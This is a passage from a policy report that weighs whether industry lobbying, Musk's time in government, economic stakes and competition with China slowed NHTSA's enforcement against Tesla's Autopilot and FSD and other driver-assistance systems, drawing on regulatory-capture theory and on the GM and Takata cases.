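A safety standard for driver monitoring would remove much of NHTSA's burden of proof. Manufacturers must recall cars that fail to meet a federal standard unless the failure is inconsequential for safety, so the agency would only have to show that a car failed the test, without arguing over what its driver should have done. But NHTSA is even slower at writing rules than at investigating defects. Congress ordered 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 the agency had issued six of them, all late, according to the Congressional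 Research Service. By December 2024 it had completed 38 of the 57 that Congress required in three transport laws since 2012. No law has yet ordered it to write a standard for Level 2 systems as a whole, and in its 2027 budget request the agency says its rule-writers will concentrate on deregulation.

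## Has industry influence slowed enforcement?

Car makers have been trying to influence NHTSA for decades. They hire its former officials and lobby the politicians who oversee it, and in 2025 Elon Musk went further by joining the government. Some of this pressure seems to have partly worked. But nobody has shown that it delayed a particular driver-assistance case, and NHTSA was slow before Musk held office.

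### What would count as capture

Economists and political scientists use the term "regulatory capture" when an industry gets a regulator to serve its interests. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule" industries obtain regulation for themselves and that it mainly serves their interests. He thought industries wanted the state's power to coerce because it could keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products and fix prices. His main example was the limits that states put on truck weights in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

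Stigler's theory of regulatory capture fits car safety badly, because car makers are not asking NHTSA to keep rivals out and would mostly like it to do less. His claim that industry acquires regulation "as a rule" was also too strong, as a critique in the economics publication ProMarket points out. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes a version that fits better, called corrosive capture, in which companies get a regulator to weaken its rules or enforce them feebly.

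Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose regulatory capture far too easily. They argue that anyone alleging it should say what the public interest required, specifically enough for others to dispute, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. The accuser should also show that the industry pursued this shift effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Evidence that the industry had a motive is a reason to investigate, but it is not enough to establish capture.

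Showing that industry influence slowed enforcement on driver assistance would require evidence that NHTSA departed from the public interest, that the industry acted to bring that about, and that nothing else explains the delay equally well. The last condition is hard to meet because slow approvals and difficult law already explain much of the delay.

The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the laws Congress has passed. By that standard, NHTSA fell short when it missed the deadline for a rule on detecting impaired drivers. Its investigations are harder to judge because the time limits they overrun are the defects office's own targets. NHTSA spent 517 days on the first stage of its case on FSD in poor visibility, which was slow by the agency's standard but did not break a law.

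Regulatory capture need not involve money or jobs. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators may favour an industry because they see its people as their own kind, look up to them or move in the same circles. He cites experiments in which people sorted into groups at random still trusted members of their own group more. He also describes a 2010 visit to a bank by staff setting up a new consumer-protection agency. Someone from another regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to a bank executive who had mistaken them for one of the visiting staff.

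Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to prove that this kind of influence decided an outcome, since regulators always have other reasons for what they believe. In a later essay, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he conceded that regulatory decisions are "always overdetermined", meaning that they have more causes than they need. The theory can therefore suggest where to look for influence here, but a lenient decision alone cannot confirm it.

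### Staff who move between NHTSA and car makers

The most damaging evidence about NHTSA concerns Toyota. According to a National Public Radio report carried by WFAE (2014), two NHTSA employees went to work for the company, whose own documents credited them with helping to persuade the agency to limit an investigation. Another internal document, from July 2009, listed Toyota's "wins" with regulators, including delays to safety rules. *Essays on Product Recall Decision and Effect* (Singh, 2021) reports that the document put the savings from a negotiated recall of Camry equipment at $100 million.

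These documents record what the company wanted and what it believed it had achieved, which outsiders rarely see, but they need some caution. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which a railway lawyer predicted that the industry's new regulator would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have cited it ever since as evidence of capture, though it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected. Toyota's list is stronger evidence because it reports results, but whoever compiled it had reason to make the company's lobbying look worthwhile.

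After the Toyota affair, two senators asked the Transportation Department's inspector general whether former colleagues could influence NHTSA's defect investigations. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2011) identified 63 people who had moved between NHTSA and the industry since 1984, 40 of them to the industry and 23 to NHTSA. Four of the 40 had run NHTSA. The auditors also reviewed 65 investigations, including 19 in which defects staff had worked on cases involving a former employer. The other 46 involved Toyota, Honda, Nissan or Volkswagen, which either employed former NHTSA officials or used law firms that did.

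Ten of the 19 cases ended with a recall or some other action by the company, as did 24 of the 46. Neither share differed significantly from what the auditors found in a broader sample of cases. None of the 18 members of the defects office they interviewed could recall pressure that had swayed a decision. The auditors concluded that they had no evidence of undue influence. The worst lapses they reported involved two employees who had worked on a former employer's case within a year of joining, in 1999 and 2003, when ethics rules should have kept them off it.

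This is the most direct test of the revolving door that anyone has run at NHTSA, and it should count against the theory, but it had limits. With 19 cases, it could have detected only a large difference. Former officials had contacted NHTSA in only six of the 46. The auditors compared some of the office's cases with others, so if the whole office was lenient, both groups would look the same. They also examined only investigations that NHTSA had opened, and a former official might help a client more by persuading the office not to open one. On Kwak's account, staff who share the industry's outlook don't experience it as pressure, so they would have nothing to report in an interview. The review also came before any car maker sold a Level 2 system under a name like Autopilot.

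Truthout's *Highway agency sacrifices safety and the environment for cronyism* lists several individual careers as other examples. One is that of Diane Steed, who overrode her staff's recommendation that NHTSA order safer designs for sport utility vehicles and left in 1989 to set up an industry group that fought fuel-economy rules. Her decision to overrule her staff is stronger evidence of industry influence than the job she took afterwards. But the article is an advocate's opinion piece, and the episode is far too old to be evidence about driver assistance.

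The Associated Press (2023) reported that Stephen Ridella, who ran NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, resigned in June 2023, days after the inspector general published a harsh audit of his office, and went to work for Zoox, Amazon's autonomous-vehicle company. He had joined NHTSA in 2006 after a long career in the car industry. The Autopilot investigation was nearly two years old when he left.

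Nothing public suggests that Ridella held the Autopilot case back. An official who hopes for a job in the industry has some reason not to antagonise it, but Zoox is a potential rival to Tesla in robotaxis, so the prospect of working there would hardly have made him lenient with Tesla. The audit is also a simpler explanation for his departure.

Kwak's theory may fit the older manufacturers better than Tesla. NHTSA's staff told the DOT Office of Inspector General (2023) that they prioritize cooperative relationships with manufacturers, which could reflect a shared outlook or simply be a sensible way to get recalls without a lawsuit. Musk, by contrast, has often attacked the agency in public, so officials seem less likely to see him as one of their own, though they may still go easy on him out of admiration or fear.

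### Does lobbying buy fewer recalls?

Statistical evidence on lobbying points more clearly to industry influence. Singh compared car makers' lobbying spending with their recalls and estimated that each additional $417,000 or so was associated with one fewer voluntary recall. Recalls demanded by NHTSA also became less likely as lobbying rose, so the agency did not offset the drop in voluntary ones. The published version, *Lobbying and Product Recalls* (Singh and Grewal, 2023), used nine years of data and reached the same conclusion.

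A simple correlation between lobbying and recalls would prove little, because a company expecting trouble over a defect might lobby more, and one with healthy profits might both lobby more and build better cars. The researchers therefore used a technique that tries to isolate changes in lobbying unrelated to defects in a company's cars. It works only if the factor they use to isolate those changes affects recalls solely through lobbying, which nobody can fully verify.

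The size of the estimate is also a bit suspicious. Singh notes that 919 recalls in 2016 cost the industry about $22.1 billion, or roughly $24 million each. If spending $417,000 prevented one recall of that size, car makers would earn back their money more than fifty times over, and it would be strange for them not to lobby far more. The average is misleading, since a few enormous recalls dominate it and a company would find it easier to avoid a small one. Still, the $417,000 figure is better treated as evidence that lobbying and recalls are linked than as the price of avoiding a recall.

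Car makers could influence NHTSA by lobbying Congress, without having to persuade the agency's investigators. The Senate must confirm the president's nominee to head NHTSA, and congressional committees control the agency's budget and can call its officials to hearings. Singh also points out that NHTSA administrators sometimes become lobbyists, as David Strickland did.

However, the study covers ordinary defects. In the dissertation version, Singh analysed seven categories, such as engines, suspension and exterior lighting, and left out those that accounted for less than 2 per cent of recalls. One of the omitted categories was forward collision avoidance, which is about the closest on the list to driver assistance. The results make it more believable that lobbying affects NHTSA in general, but they don't show that it slowed the Autopilot or BlueCruise cases.

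Press coverage seems to weaken lobbying's effect on recalls. Singh and Grewal found that lobbying had less influence on recalls that attracted media attention. A separate study of 3,747 car recalls from 2008 to 2022 found that carmakers were less likely to lobby on recall issues in the quarter after bad press, according to Newswise's *When media attention gets hot companies often cut back on lobbying*. Lobbyists told the researchers that they step back when coverage turns too negative.

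If that pattern holds for driver assistance, Tesla should gain less from quiet lobbying than its rivals do, because journalists write about nearly every serious Autopilot crash they hear of. Lobbying's effects would be more likely to show up among manufacturers whose systems get little coverage.

### The campaign against Missy Cummings

In October 2021, two months after opening its main Autopilot investigation, NHTSA chose Mary "Missy" Cummings as its senior safety adviser. Cummings was a Duke University engineering professor and former Navy pilot who had criticised Autopilot. Musk wrote on Twitter on 19 October that her record was "extremely biased against Tesla". By the next afternoon, a group of Tesla supporters had collected nearly 10,000 signatures on a petition against her, TTNews reported.

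Pete Buttigieg, then Transportation Secretary, responded by urging Musk to contact him directly about his concerns, according to Fox Business' *Buttigieg invites Elon Musk to chat*. The department later ordered Cummings to recuse herself from anything concerning Tesla, which the Wall Street Journal reported and a department spokesperson confirmed, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *NHTSA Safety Advisor Dr. Mary "Missy" Cummings ordered to recuse herself*. She stayed about a year and has since said she is "not anti-Tesla" but opposes the irresponsible use of new technology, Fortune (2023) reported.

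Of the episodes involving Tesla, this one comes closest to meeting the checklist. Musk said publicly what he objected to, and NHTSA could then no longer have a leading critic of Autopilot work on matters involving Tesla, which had reported the most driver-assistance crashes. But the public record shows a campaign by Musk and his followers, not a formal effort by Tesla.

Officials could reasonably have had Cummings recuse herself from Tesla matters even if Musk had never mentioned her. She had sat on the board of Veoneer, a supplier of driver-assistance technology that promoted lidar, a laser-based sensor that Musk had scorned and Tesla's rivals had adopted. Federal ethics rules restrict officials' work for a year on matters that could directly affect the finances of a company where they were recently a director. That rule applies more clearly to a case about Veoneer than to one about Tesla,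 but any finding that Tesla needed better sensors could have helped a company selling them.

The campaign also had no clear effect on the pace of enforcement. NHTSA upgraded the Autopilot investigation to an engineering analysis in June 2022, during her year at the agency. The first stage had taken about 300 days, longer than the office's target but shorter than its recent average. The campaign may have done more damage by deterring other experts who saw what happened to her, but no one appears to have asked them.

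Carpenter and Moss mention models of capture in which the regulator wants to serve the public but holds back for fear of political or legal retaliation. These models suit this episode better than Stigler's, in which industry buys favours from regulators. Fear of retaliation would be very hard to detect afterwards, because an official who avoids a fight leaves no record of doing so.

### Musk in government

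Musk spent heavily to help elect Donald Trump in 2024. He then led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the new administration's cost-cutting team, until the end of May 2025. In February 2025, his team was cutting jobs at NHTSA while the agency had several investigations of Tesla open. Musk had accused the agency of holding back self-driving technology with its investigations and recalls, Condon reported. Trump said the cuts involved no conflict of interest and that the administration would deal with any that arose, according to CarDealershipGuy News.

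Whatever the cuts were for, the conflict of interest was obvious, because the head of a company under investigation had power over the investigators' jobs. Civil servants did not need an explicit threat to notice. Daniel Greene, in *Don't throw auto safety in reverse*, a 2025 article for the National Consumers League, wrote that the dismissals included several members of the defects office and that remaining staff could not open their former colleagues' files. Losing access to files could slow a case, but Greene is an advocate and gives no source for either claim.

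There is no evidence that Musk's team cut NHTSA to protect Tesla. The February dismissals affected probationary employees across the government. Most of the staff NHTSA lost in 2025 left later, taking financial incentives that the government offered widely.

The timing also limits how much of the delay Musk could have caused. He was in government for about 130 of the 517 days that the first stage of the poor-visibility case lasted. Even if NHTSA had done no work on the case in those 130 days, the remaining 387 would be more than three times the office's target. Staff cuts can slow a case long after the person who ordered them has left, so he could still have contributed to the later delay. But several Tesla cases were already late when he arrived, and the office was also late with cases against other manufacturers.

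Industry influence is more plausible in the change to crash reporting. Tesla had criticised NHTSA's order that companies report crashes, and Condon wrote that watchdogs feared the government would abolish the order. In April 2025, while Musk was still in office, NHTSA announced the amendment that freed makers of Level 2 systems from reporting a crash merely because a car needed towing. Tesla had reported most of the Level 2 crashes, so it probably gained the most.

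NHTSA said it amended the crash-reporting order to spare its staff from handling reports that were seldom useful, which is plausible. The administration was also cutting regulation generally. If Tesla wanted the order eliminated, it got much less than that, since NHTSA kept the 30-second window and the requirement to report any crash with a death or an airbag deployment. In May 2026 the agency refused a request to remove Level 2 systems from the order.

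NHTSA has also become more aggressive towards Tesla since Musk left. It opened an audit of the company's late crash reports in August 2025 and an investigation of FSD's traffic violations that October. In March 2026 it upgraded the poor-visibility case. In a July 2026 letter, it questioned four of Musk's posts and required Tesla to state, for each relevant software change, whether it intends to file a recall and, if not, its technical or legal basis for declining (NHTSA (2026)).

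An agency under Tesla's control would not have sent that letter, which rules out the strong form of capture, where the regulator simply serves the company. Some temporary influence in early 2025 is still possible, because all of these steps came after Musk had left.

### 103 investigations against 224

Greene argues that the party in power makes a large difference. He writes that the first Trump administration "initiated only 103" investigations of potential safety defects, while the Biden administration "conducted 224". He gives no source for these figures, which cover every manufacturer and every kind of defect, not only driver assistance.

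"Conduct" and "initiate" may not mean the same thing. An administration conducts every investigation open during its term, including those it inherited, but initiates only the new ones. Other counts suggest that the 224 investigations include inherited ones. The inspector general's 2023 audit counted 31 investigations opened in 2021, and the law firms' counts for 2024 come to about 40. If all 224 were new, NHTSA must have opened about 150 in 2022 and 2023, or 75 a year. That would be roughly twice the rate in 2024 and in 2018 and 2019, when the office opened 69 cases in two years under Trump.

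The larger figure probably includes inherited cases or types of inquiry that the smaller one leaves out, so the gap between the administrations is probably narrower than it appears, though there may well be one. It is also possible that NHTSA had two extraordinary years.

NHTSA's record on Tesla gives Greene's argument some support. The agency closed its first Autopilot investigation in January 2017 and did not open another until August 2021, although consumer groups complained and people continued to die in crashes with Autopilot on. That gap covers all of Trump's first term and the first seven months of Biden's.

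However, a president who promises less regulation and then delivers it is not necessarily acting on the industry's behalf. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to count as capture when voters have endorsed it through elections than when an agency quietly adopts it alone. A change of party could therefore explain fewer investigations even if no company influenced NHTSA. Greene would need to show that car makers obtained the change for his figures to be evidence of capture, and he doesn't try to.

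### Telling influence from caution

A cautious regulator can look much like one captured by industry. Both open cases late, give companies more time to answer and accept the remedies they prefer. Other evidence could distinguish the two, and some of it would not be hard to collect.

The most useful evidence would be NHTSA's internal records of who wanted to do what. If investigators kept asking for more data before pressing Tesla, that would suggest caution. If they recommended an upgrade or a recall request and managers refused soon after hearing from the company or the White House, that would be strong evidence of influence. The inspector general has access to the files and looked for something like this in the 65 older cases, but no one appears to have done the same for driver assistance.

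Comparing companies could also help distinguish influence from legal caution. Caution about an untested legal theory should slow every case that relies on it, whereas influence should mostly help companies with political weight. The Ford BlueCruise case got through its first stage in about half the time that Tesla's poor-visibility case took, which fits influence by Tesla. But the cases differed in size and other ways, and two companies are too few to separate the explanations. Singh and Grewal's method needs many recalls, and driver assistance has had only a handful.

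If Musk's months in government slowed enforcement against Tesla, work on its cases should have slowed more than work on other manufacturers' cases between January and May 2025, then picked up after he left. NHTSA's public files show when cases opened, moved up a stage or closed, and include some of the letters in between, but they don't show how many people worked on a case each month. The agency's internal time and assignment records might show this, and Congress or the inspector general could ask for them.

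NHTSA publishes many of its memos granting companies more time to answer its questions, so outside researchers could already count how often it gives each manufacturer extra time, and how much, for requests of similar length. Tesla received four extensions in the traffic-violation case alone. If Tesla gets no more extra time than Honda or Ford, its extensions probably just reflect the agency's usual practice. A clear difference would need explaining, although Tesla also receives unusually long lists of questions. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

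## Do jobs, markets and national competition slow enforcement?

Officials may go easy on a car maker even without lobbying, because they fear a penalty would hurt the economy. A sales ban or forced recall at a big manufacturer could put factory workers and suppliers out of work, cost shareholders money and perhaps help China take the lead in self-driving cars. The official who ordered it would be blamed within days, whereas waiting would lead to some extra crashes over several years, which most people would blame on the drivers.

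Tesla's finances strengthen the argument. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*, reports that operating income fell 56 per cent from a year earlier, on revenue of $28.05 billion. Operating income was only 2.6 per cent of revenue, so a few weeks without American sales could have turned the quarter into a loss. Yet investors value the company at about $1.45 trillion, roughly 14 times a year's revenue. This is the 3.76 billion shares listed in Tesla's *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) multiplied by the 21 October closing price of $386.47, reported by 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. Much of that value depends on the belief that Tesla's cars will soon drive themselves. A federal finding that Tesla had oversold FSD could damage that belief, and pension savers who hold Tesla through index funds would share the loss.

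The share of the world's cars made in the United States has also fallen, from 46 per cent in 1965 to 14.7 per cent now, according to ITIF's *America Needs an Industrial Strategy for Motor Vehicles* (2026), a think-tank report that calls for a national plan to meet Chinese competition. An official who accepts the report's account could reasonably hesitate to punish a successful American manufacturer.

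The director of California's DMV came close to saying this when he called Tesla "very important to the state" and gave the company another chance. No federal official appears to have cited the same reason for moving slowly on a driver-assistance case.

### What a recall or a fine would cost

Recall costs are a poor explanation for the delay over Autopilot. Tesla fixed nearly all of the two million recalled cars by download, without buying parts or paying dealers. General Motors expected to spend about $1.2 billion to replace airbag inflators in some 7 million vehicles, or roughly $170 per vehicle. At that rate, the Autopilot recall would have cost Tesla about $350 million. Investors were not alarmed either. Tesla's shares closed about 1 per cent higher on the day the recall became public, although the whole market rose.

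Software recalls are cheap only if software can fix the problem. In the poor-visibility case, NHTSA might conclude that cameras alone don't work well enough in fog and that the cars need radar. Adding radar to 3.2 million vehicles would cost well over $500 million even if each installation cost only as much as an airbag repair, and it would probably cost much more. Tesla could instead program FSD to switch off in fog, which would cost little but make FSD less attractive. Economic stakes could therefore matter more in this case than they did in the Autopilot recall.

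NHTSA's fines are small for companies of this size. Under eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49*, each vehicle counts as a separate violation, but the total is capped at about $139 million, which a company reaches at about 5,000 vehicles. If Tesla should have recalled all 3.2 million cars in the poor-visibility case and didn't, the maximum fine would be about $43 a car.

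| Compared with | Amount | The cap as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's revenue, January to September 2026 | $78.7 billion | 0.18% |
| Tesla's net profit, same period | $2.4 billion | 5.9% |
| General Motors' revenue, 2024 | $187 billion | 0.07% |
| Tesla's market value, October 2026 | $1.45 trillion | 0.01% |

The maximum fine equals about half a day of Tesla's revenue, or a fall of four cents in its share price. Profit is a better test of whether a fine hurts, and by that measure the fine is noticeable but far from dangerous. Officials would have no reason to think it could endanger jobs at Tesla. The revenue and profit figures are from 刘 (2026), *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展*, a Chinese newspaper's account of the company's results.

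The penalty cap is also too low to deter delay when a repair is expensive. At 5 per cent interest, a company that puts off a $1.2 billion repair for a little over two years saves about as much as the maximum penalty. Delaying a software fix saves almost nothing, so even a modest fine should outweigh the cost of the recall. Such a recall mainly threatens the company's reputation and its position in lawsuits, because it puts a description of the defect on the public record.

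### The value of the name

A finding that Tesla had missold FSD could cost the company much more than a recall would. 刘 reports that Tesla had 1.74 million paying FSD customers at the end of September 2026, 67 per cent more than a year earlier. If each of them paid the American subscription price of $99 a month, FSD would bring in about $2.1 billion a year. Actual revenue is probably lower, since the total includes people who bought the software outright. At $2.1 billion, FSD would bring in 2 per cent of Tesla's revenue, but the sum would equal about two-thirds of its net profit at this year's pace. Supplying software to one more customer also costs far less than supplying a car.

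Refunds would be the largest direct cost. Refunding $8,000 per buyer, about the least that Californians paid for the option, would cost Tesla $800 million for every 100,000 buyers. That is slightly more than its net profit for the third quarter. A regulator concerned about jobs and shareholders could reasonably worry about such an order, and Tesla would fight it far harder than a software recall.

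But a ruling without refunds seems to have done Tesla little commercial damage. California found both of Tesla's driver-assistance names misleading in December 2025. The number of FSD customers still rose from 1.28 million at the end of March to 1.74 million at the end of September, and more than three-quarters of new Teslas delivered in North America in the third quarter came with FSD. Growth might have been faster without the ruling, and Tesla had given new buyers a reason to subscribe by removing Autosteer from the standard car. Still, the FTC or a state could probably have ordered Tesla to change its claims years ago without putting the company at risk.

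### General Motors and its government owner

If economic stakes ever softened NHTSA's enforcement, they most likely did so from 2009 to 2013, when the US government owned part of General Motors. After rescuing GM and Chrysler during the financial crisis, the government at first held about 61 per cent of GM through the Treasury, which sold its last shares in December 2013. *A Retrospective Look at Rescuing and Restructuring General Motors and Chrysler* (Goolsbee and Krueger, 2015), by two economists who served in the Obama administration, examines the decision to rescue the companies. In 2009, an industry economist predicted that government ownership would bring policies favouring GM and Chrysler (Diem, 2009, *Analyst Predicts U.S. Policy Makers Will Favor GM, Chrysler*).

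Two months after the Treasury sold its last GM shares, GM began recalling cars with faulty ignition switches, which could stall the engine and disable the airbags. A compensation fund later linked 124 deaths to the fault. The Fiscal Times' *Did the Obama White House Protect GM?* (2014), an opinion column, noted that NHTSA had 204 complaints about stalling Chevrolet Cobalts by 2011. When a congressman asked about the cars in 2010, NHTSA told him it had "insufficient evidence" to open a defect investigation. The column contrasted this with NHTSA's penalties against Toyota in the same period.

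The dates do not fit well with the accusation that government ownership of GM slowed the response to its defective cars. Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* (2014) points out that GM built the cars in the first recalls before its 2009 reorganisation. In 2007, when the government owned none of GM, NHTSA turned down a proposal to investigate the airbag failures. It made the same mistake in 2010, so government ownership is not needed to explain the second refusal, though it could have made staff less willing to look again.

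The Transportation Department's inspector general found a more ordinary explanation in NHTSA's training and procedures. Grigorian and Englund, in *DOT Issues Scathing Internal Report of NHTSA’s Defect Investigation Processes*, summarise the June 2015 audit that followed the recalls. The staff who interpreted statistical tests of manufacturers' data had no training in statistics. They did not consistently work out what the results would look like if there were no defect, so they could not tell a real pattern from chance. One person made the first check of each consumer complaint, relying mainly on experience and informal guidance. The panel that decided which cases to open did not document its reasons for declining others, which makes favouritism hard to prove or rule out.

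GM also hid the fault. In September 2015 it agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle criminal charges of wire fraud and of concealing a safety defect from NHTSA. Prosecutors said the concealment ran from about spring 2012 to February 2014, and the government was a shareholder for most of that time. If GM had counted on NHTSA to protect it, it would have had less reason to hide the defect.

The criminal settlement is better evidence that economic stakes affect penalties. Prosecutors deferred the case against GM for three years and then dropped it, and they charged no employees. Under the Justice Department's written policy, prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company should consider the harm to employees, pension holders and shareholders who did nothing wrong. GM's size was therefore a legitimate reason for leniency, although prosecutors also gave it credit for cooperating. Toyota received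 the same kind of deal in 2014 and paid $1.2 billion, $300 million more than GM. That difference fits the suspicion that American companies get better treatment, but it is weak evidence because the two cases were quite different.

NHTSA's own fine against GM in May 2014 was $35 million, about two hours of the company's revenue, because the law allowed no more. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Maximum Civil Penalties on the Rise* (2012) explains that the cap would rise to that amount in October 2013. Congress voted in 2015 to triple the cap once NHTSA issued a rule on how it sets penalties, which it did (NHTSA, 2016). The penalty factors in the law include the size of the business, with particular concern for small firms, so a large car maker can hardly claim leniency on that ground.

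The rescue harmed some victims more than any leniency at NHTSA is known to have done. Steinzor (2015), a law professor, describes how GM used a liability shield from its 2009 bankruptcy against many of the lawsuits that followed the recalls. An appeals court later ruled that the shield did not cover much of the ignition-switch litigation. GM also resisted court orders that would have told owners to park their cars until repairs were done.

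### Takata's airbags

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators whose propellant broke down after years of heat and humidity, so they could explode and throw metal fragments at people in the car. The recalls grew to about 67 million inflators, the largest in US history, and no factory could make all the replacements at once. In May 2016 NHTSA spread the latest expansion over five stages running to December 2019, starting with older cars in hot, humid places.

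The staging mostly made sense, although it looks like a regulator putting an industry's convenience first. Replacement parts were so scarce in the recalls of this period that some drivers waited as long as two years for repairs, according to Steinzor. There were too few inflators for everyone, and a driver in Florida with a ten-year-old car needed one sooner than a driver in Minnesota with a newer one. But the schedule left millions of people driving with parts that NHTSA knew would eventually become dangerous.

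NHTSA may also have limited its penalty so that Takata could keep making replacements. In November 2015 it announced a $200 million penalty, but only $70 million was payable in cash, with the rest due if Takata broke its commitments. Bankrupting Takata during the recall would have left owners waiting even longer. Takata went bankrupt anyway in June 2017, months after pleading guilty to wire fraud. Economic caution can protect the public when, as in this case, the company at fault also has to supply the repair.

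General Motors had a clearer financial motive for delay. Its trucks contained Takata inflators, and in 2016 it petitioned NHTSA to exempt them from recall, arguing that its version was safe because none had ruptured on the road. GM accepted the $1.2 billion repair only after NHTSA denied the petition in November 2020. The agency took about four years to decide, but it still imposed the recall on one of the country's largest employers.

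Neither reason for patience applies well to driver assistance. A software fix needs no parts, so NHTSA does not have to choose who gets it first. A maker needs time to test an update before sending it to millions of cars, since a rushed update could introduce new faults, but that would justify a delay of weeks or months, not years.

### Do regulators treat some makers better?

Researchers have done little to test whether NHTSA favours domestic, state-owned or politically connected car makers. In *Unveiling Regulatory Operations*, Damavandi and Astvansh (2024) say that studies of car safety have focused on manufacturers and largely overlooked regulators' decisions. They collected data on 628 investigations that NHTSA opened and 577 that it closed between January 2009 and May 2021, involving 187 manufacturers. The data link each case to consumer complaints, manufacturers' reports of deaths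 and injuries, and company finances, and include cases that ended without a recall. Damavandi and Astvansh built the dataset so that others could study how NHTSA makes decisions, and did not test for favouritism themselves.

A researcher could use the data to test whether government ownership helped GM. If it did, NHTSA should have been less likely to open a case against GM for a given number of complaints and injuries between July 2009 and December 2013 than after the Treasury sold its shares. Comparing GM with similar manufacturers, such as Toyota or Ford, would show whether NHTSA's general habits changed over the same years. Comparing GM before and during government ownership would be much harder, because the data start only six months before the reorganisation. The results would also depend on how well complaints measure danger. Toyota's sudden-acceleration scandal, for instance, led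 many owners to report problems they might otherwise have ignored.

The data end in May 2021, three months before NHTSA opened its main Autopilot case, so they would not settle the question for driver assistance. They could still show whether NHTSA tends to spare some companies, which would make the suspicion about Tesla more or less plausible. Singh and Grewal's study of lobbying and recalls is the closest published substitute, but it measures political spending rather than a company's economic importance.

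### The race with China

Since 2025, national competition has been an explicit aim of federal policy on automated vehicles. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Automated Vehicle Framework* (2025) quotes Duffy as saying "we're in a race with China to out-innovate". The framework opened a faster exemption programme, previously limited to imported vehicles, to American-built ones. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the car makers' trade group, called the news "unequivocally good" and overdue in its *Statement on New NHTSA AV Framework* (2025).

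The government went further in 2026. In June it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles built only to drive themselves, which would help Tesla's Cybercab and Amazon's Zoox (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). On 30 July NHTSA announced five measures to speed up deployment, including permission for Zoox to run its vehicles commercially, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A national strategy, "America Leads", followed on 3 September.

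An agency with this mission could become reluctant to embarrass the companies it wants to win. NHTSA's investigations so far don't show that reluctance. Fischer (2026) notes in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, a Holland & Knight summary, that the strategy is not binding and leaves defect investigations, recalls and crash reporting in force. On 2 July, between the brake-pedal proposal and the July package, NHTSA sent Tesla its long letter about FSD, which demanded, among other things, to know which cars had an active FSD subscription (NHTSA). 苏 reports that the agency also made 21 requests about how Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets federal standards, and allowed only 30 days when Tesla asked for more time.

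The policy may have slowed rulemaking more than investigations. The administration is developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). But none of the rules Fischer lists deals with Level 2 driver assistance, the subject of the NTSB's recommendations in March. The agency has lost almost a third of its staff and cannot write every standard at once, and the government has chosen to start with driverless cars. Competition with China probably influenced that choice, though deregulation would have made Level 2 rules a lower priority anyway.

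Competition with China is also a poor reason to tolerate misleading names, because China has restricted them. In April 2025 its industry ministry told car makers not to use terms like "autonomous driving" in driver-assistance advertisements, and Tesla had already renamed FSD there. In August 2026 China adopted its first mandatory safety standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems (Cheng, 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*). Its companies have kept competing under these limits. Musk told investors in October that Tesla had not yet built a real lead over its Chinese rivals, 刘 reports.

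### Could slower enforcement save lives?

The best public-interest defence of going slowly is that the technology may prevent deaths. An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *National Roadway Safety Strategy* (2026). If driver assistance prevents many such deaths, an order that makes people stop using it could cause more deaths than the defect it addresses. In the department's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the Secretary cites fewer road deaths as a reason for introducing automated vehicles faster.

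A hypothetical example shows what must be true for the defence to hold. Suppose drivers use Level 2 systems for a tenth of all miles, that those miles would otherwise be as dangerous as any others, and that the systems prevent a fifth of the deaths on them. The systems would save about 730 lives a year. If NHTSA required stricter driver monitoring and a tenth of users gave up the system out of irritation, about 73 more people would die each year. But the other nine-tenths would watch the road more closely, and if that prevented 3 per cent of the remaining deaths among them, it would offset the extra deaths. If the systems' safety benefit were smaller, an even smaller reduction would be enough.

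So the defence depends on how much safer the systems make drivers in actual use, which nobody has established for FSD. It also depends on how many people a remedy would deter from using them. Most of the remedies at issue would leave the system in the car. The Autopilot recall added warnings, and California's order was about a name.

The name "Full Self-Driving" could make driving safer or more dangerous overall. A defender of Tesla could argue that it saves lives by persuading more people to buy and use the system than a duller name would, which could be true if the system is much safer than its drivers. But the name attracts users by suggesting they need not supervise, which also makes some of them supervise less.

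The evidence is much better for vehicles that need no driver. The Coalition for Reimagined Mobility (2025), a group that promotes automated transport, cites reductions of up to 92 per cent in third-party injury claims. That is the best result rather than the typical one, and it comes from systems that do all the driving. It is a reason to let companies such as Waymo expand while NHTSA watches for defects, but it provides little support for delaying action on Level 2 systems, where a human driver's attention can drift.

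## What went wrong with the 737 MAX, and does the comparison hold?

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known recent example of an American safety regulator failing to stop dangerous automation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the airliner in March 2017. Two MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. As with driver assistance, a sales promise shaped what users knew about the software, and the regulator relied heavily on the company for information. But the FAA had powers over aircraft that NHTSA has never had over cars.

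### One faulty sensor

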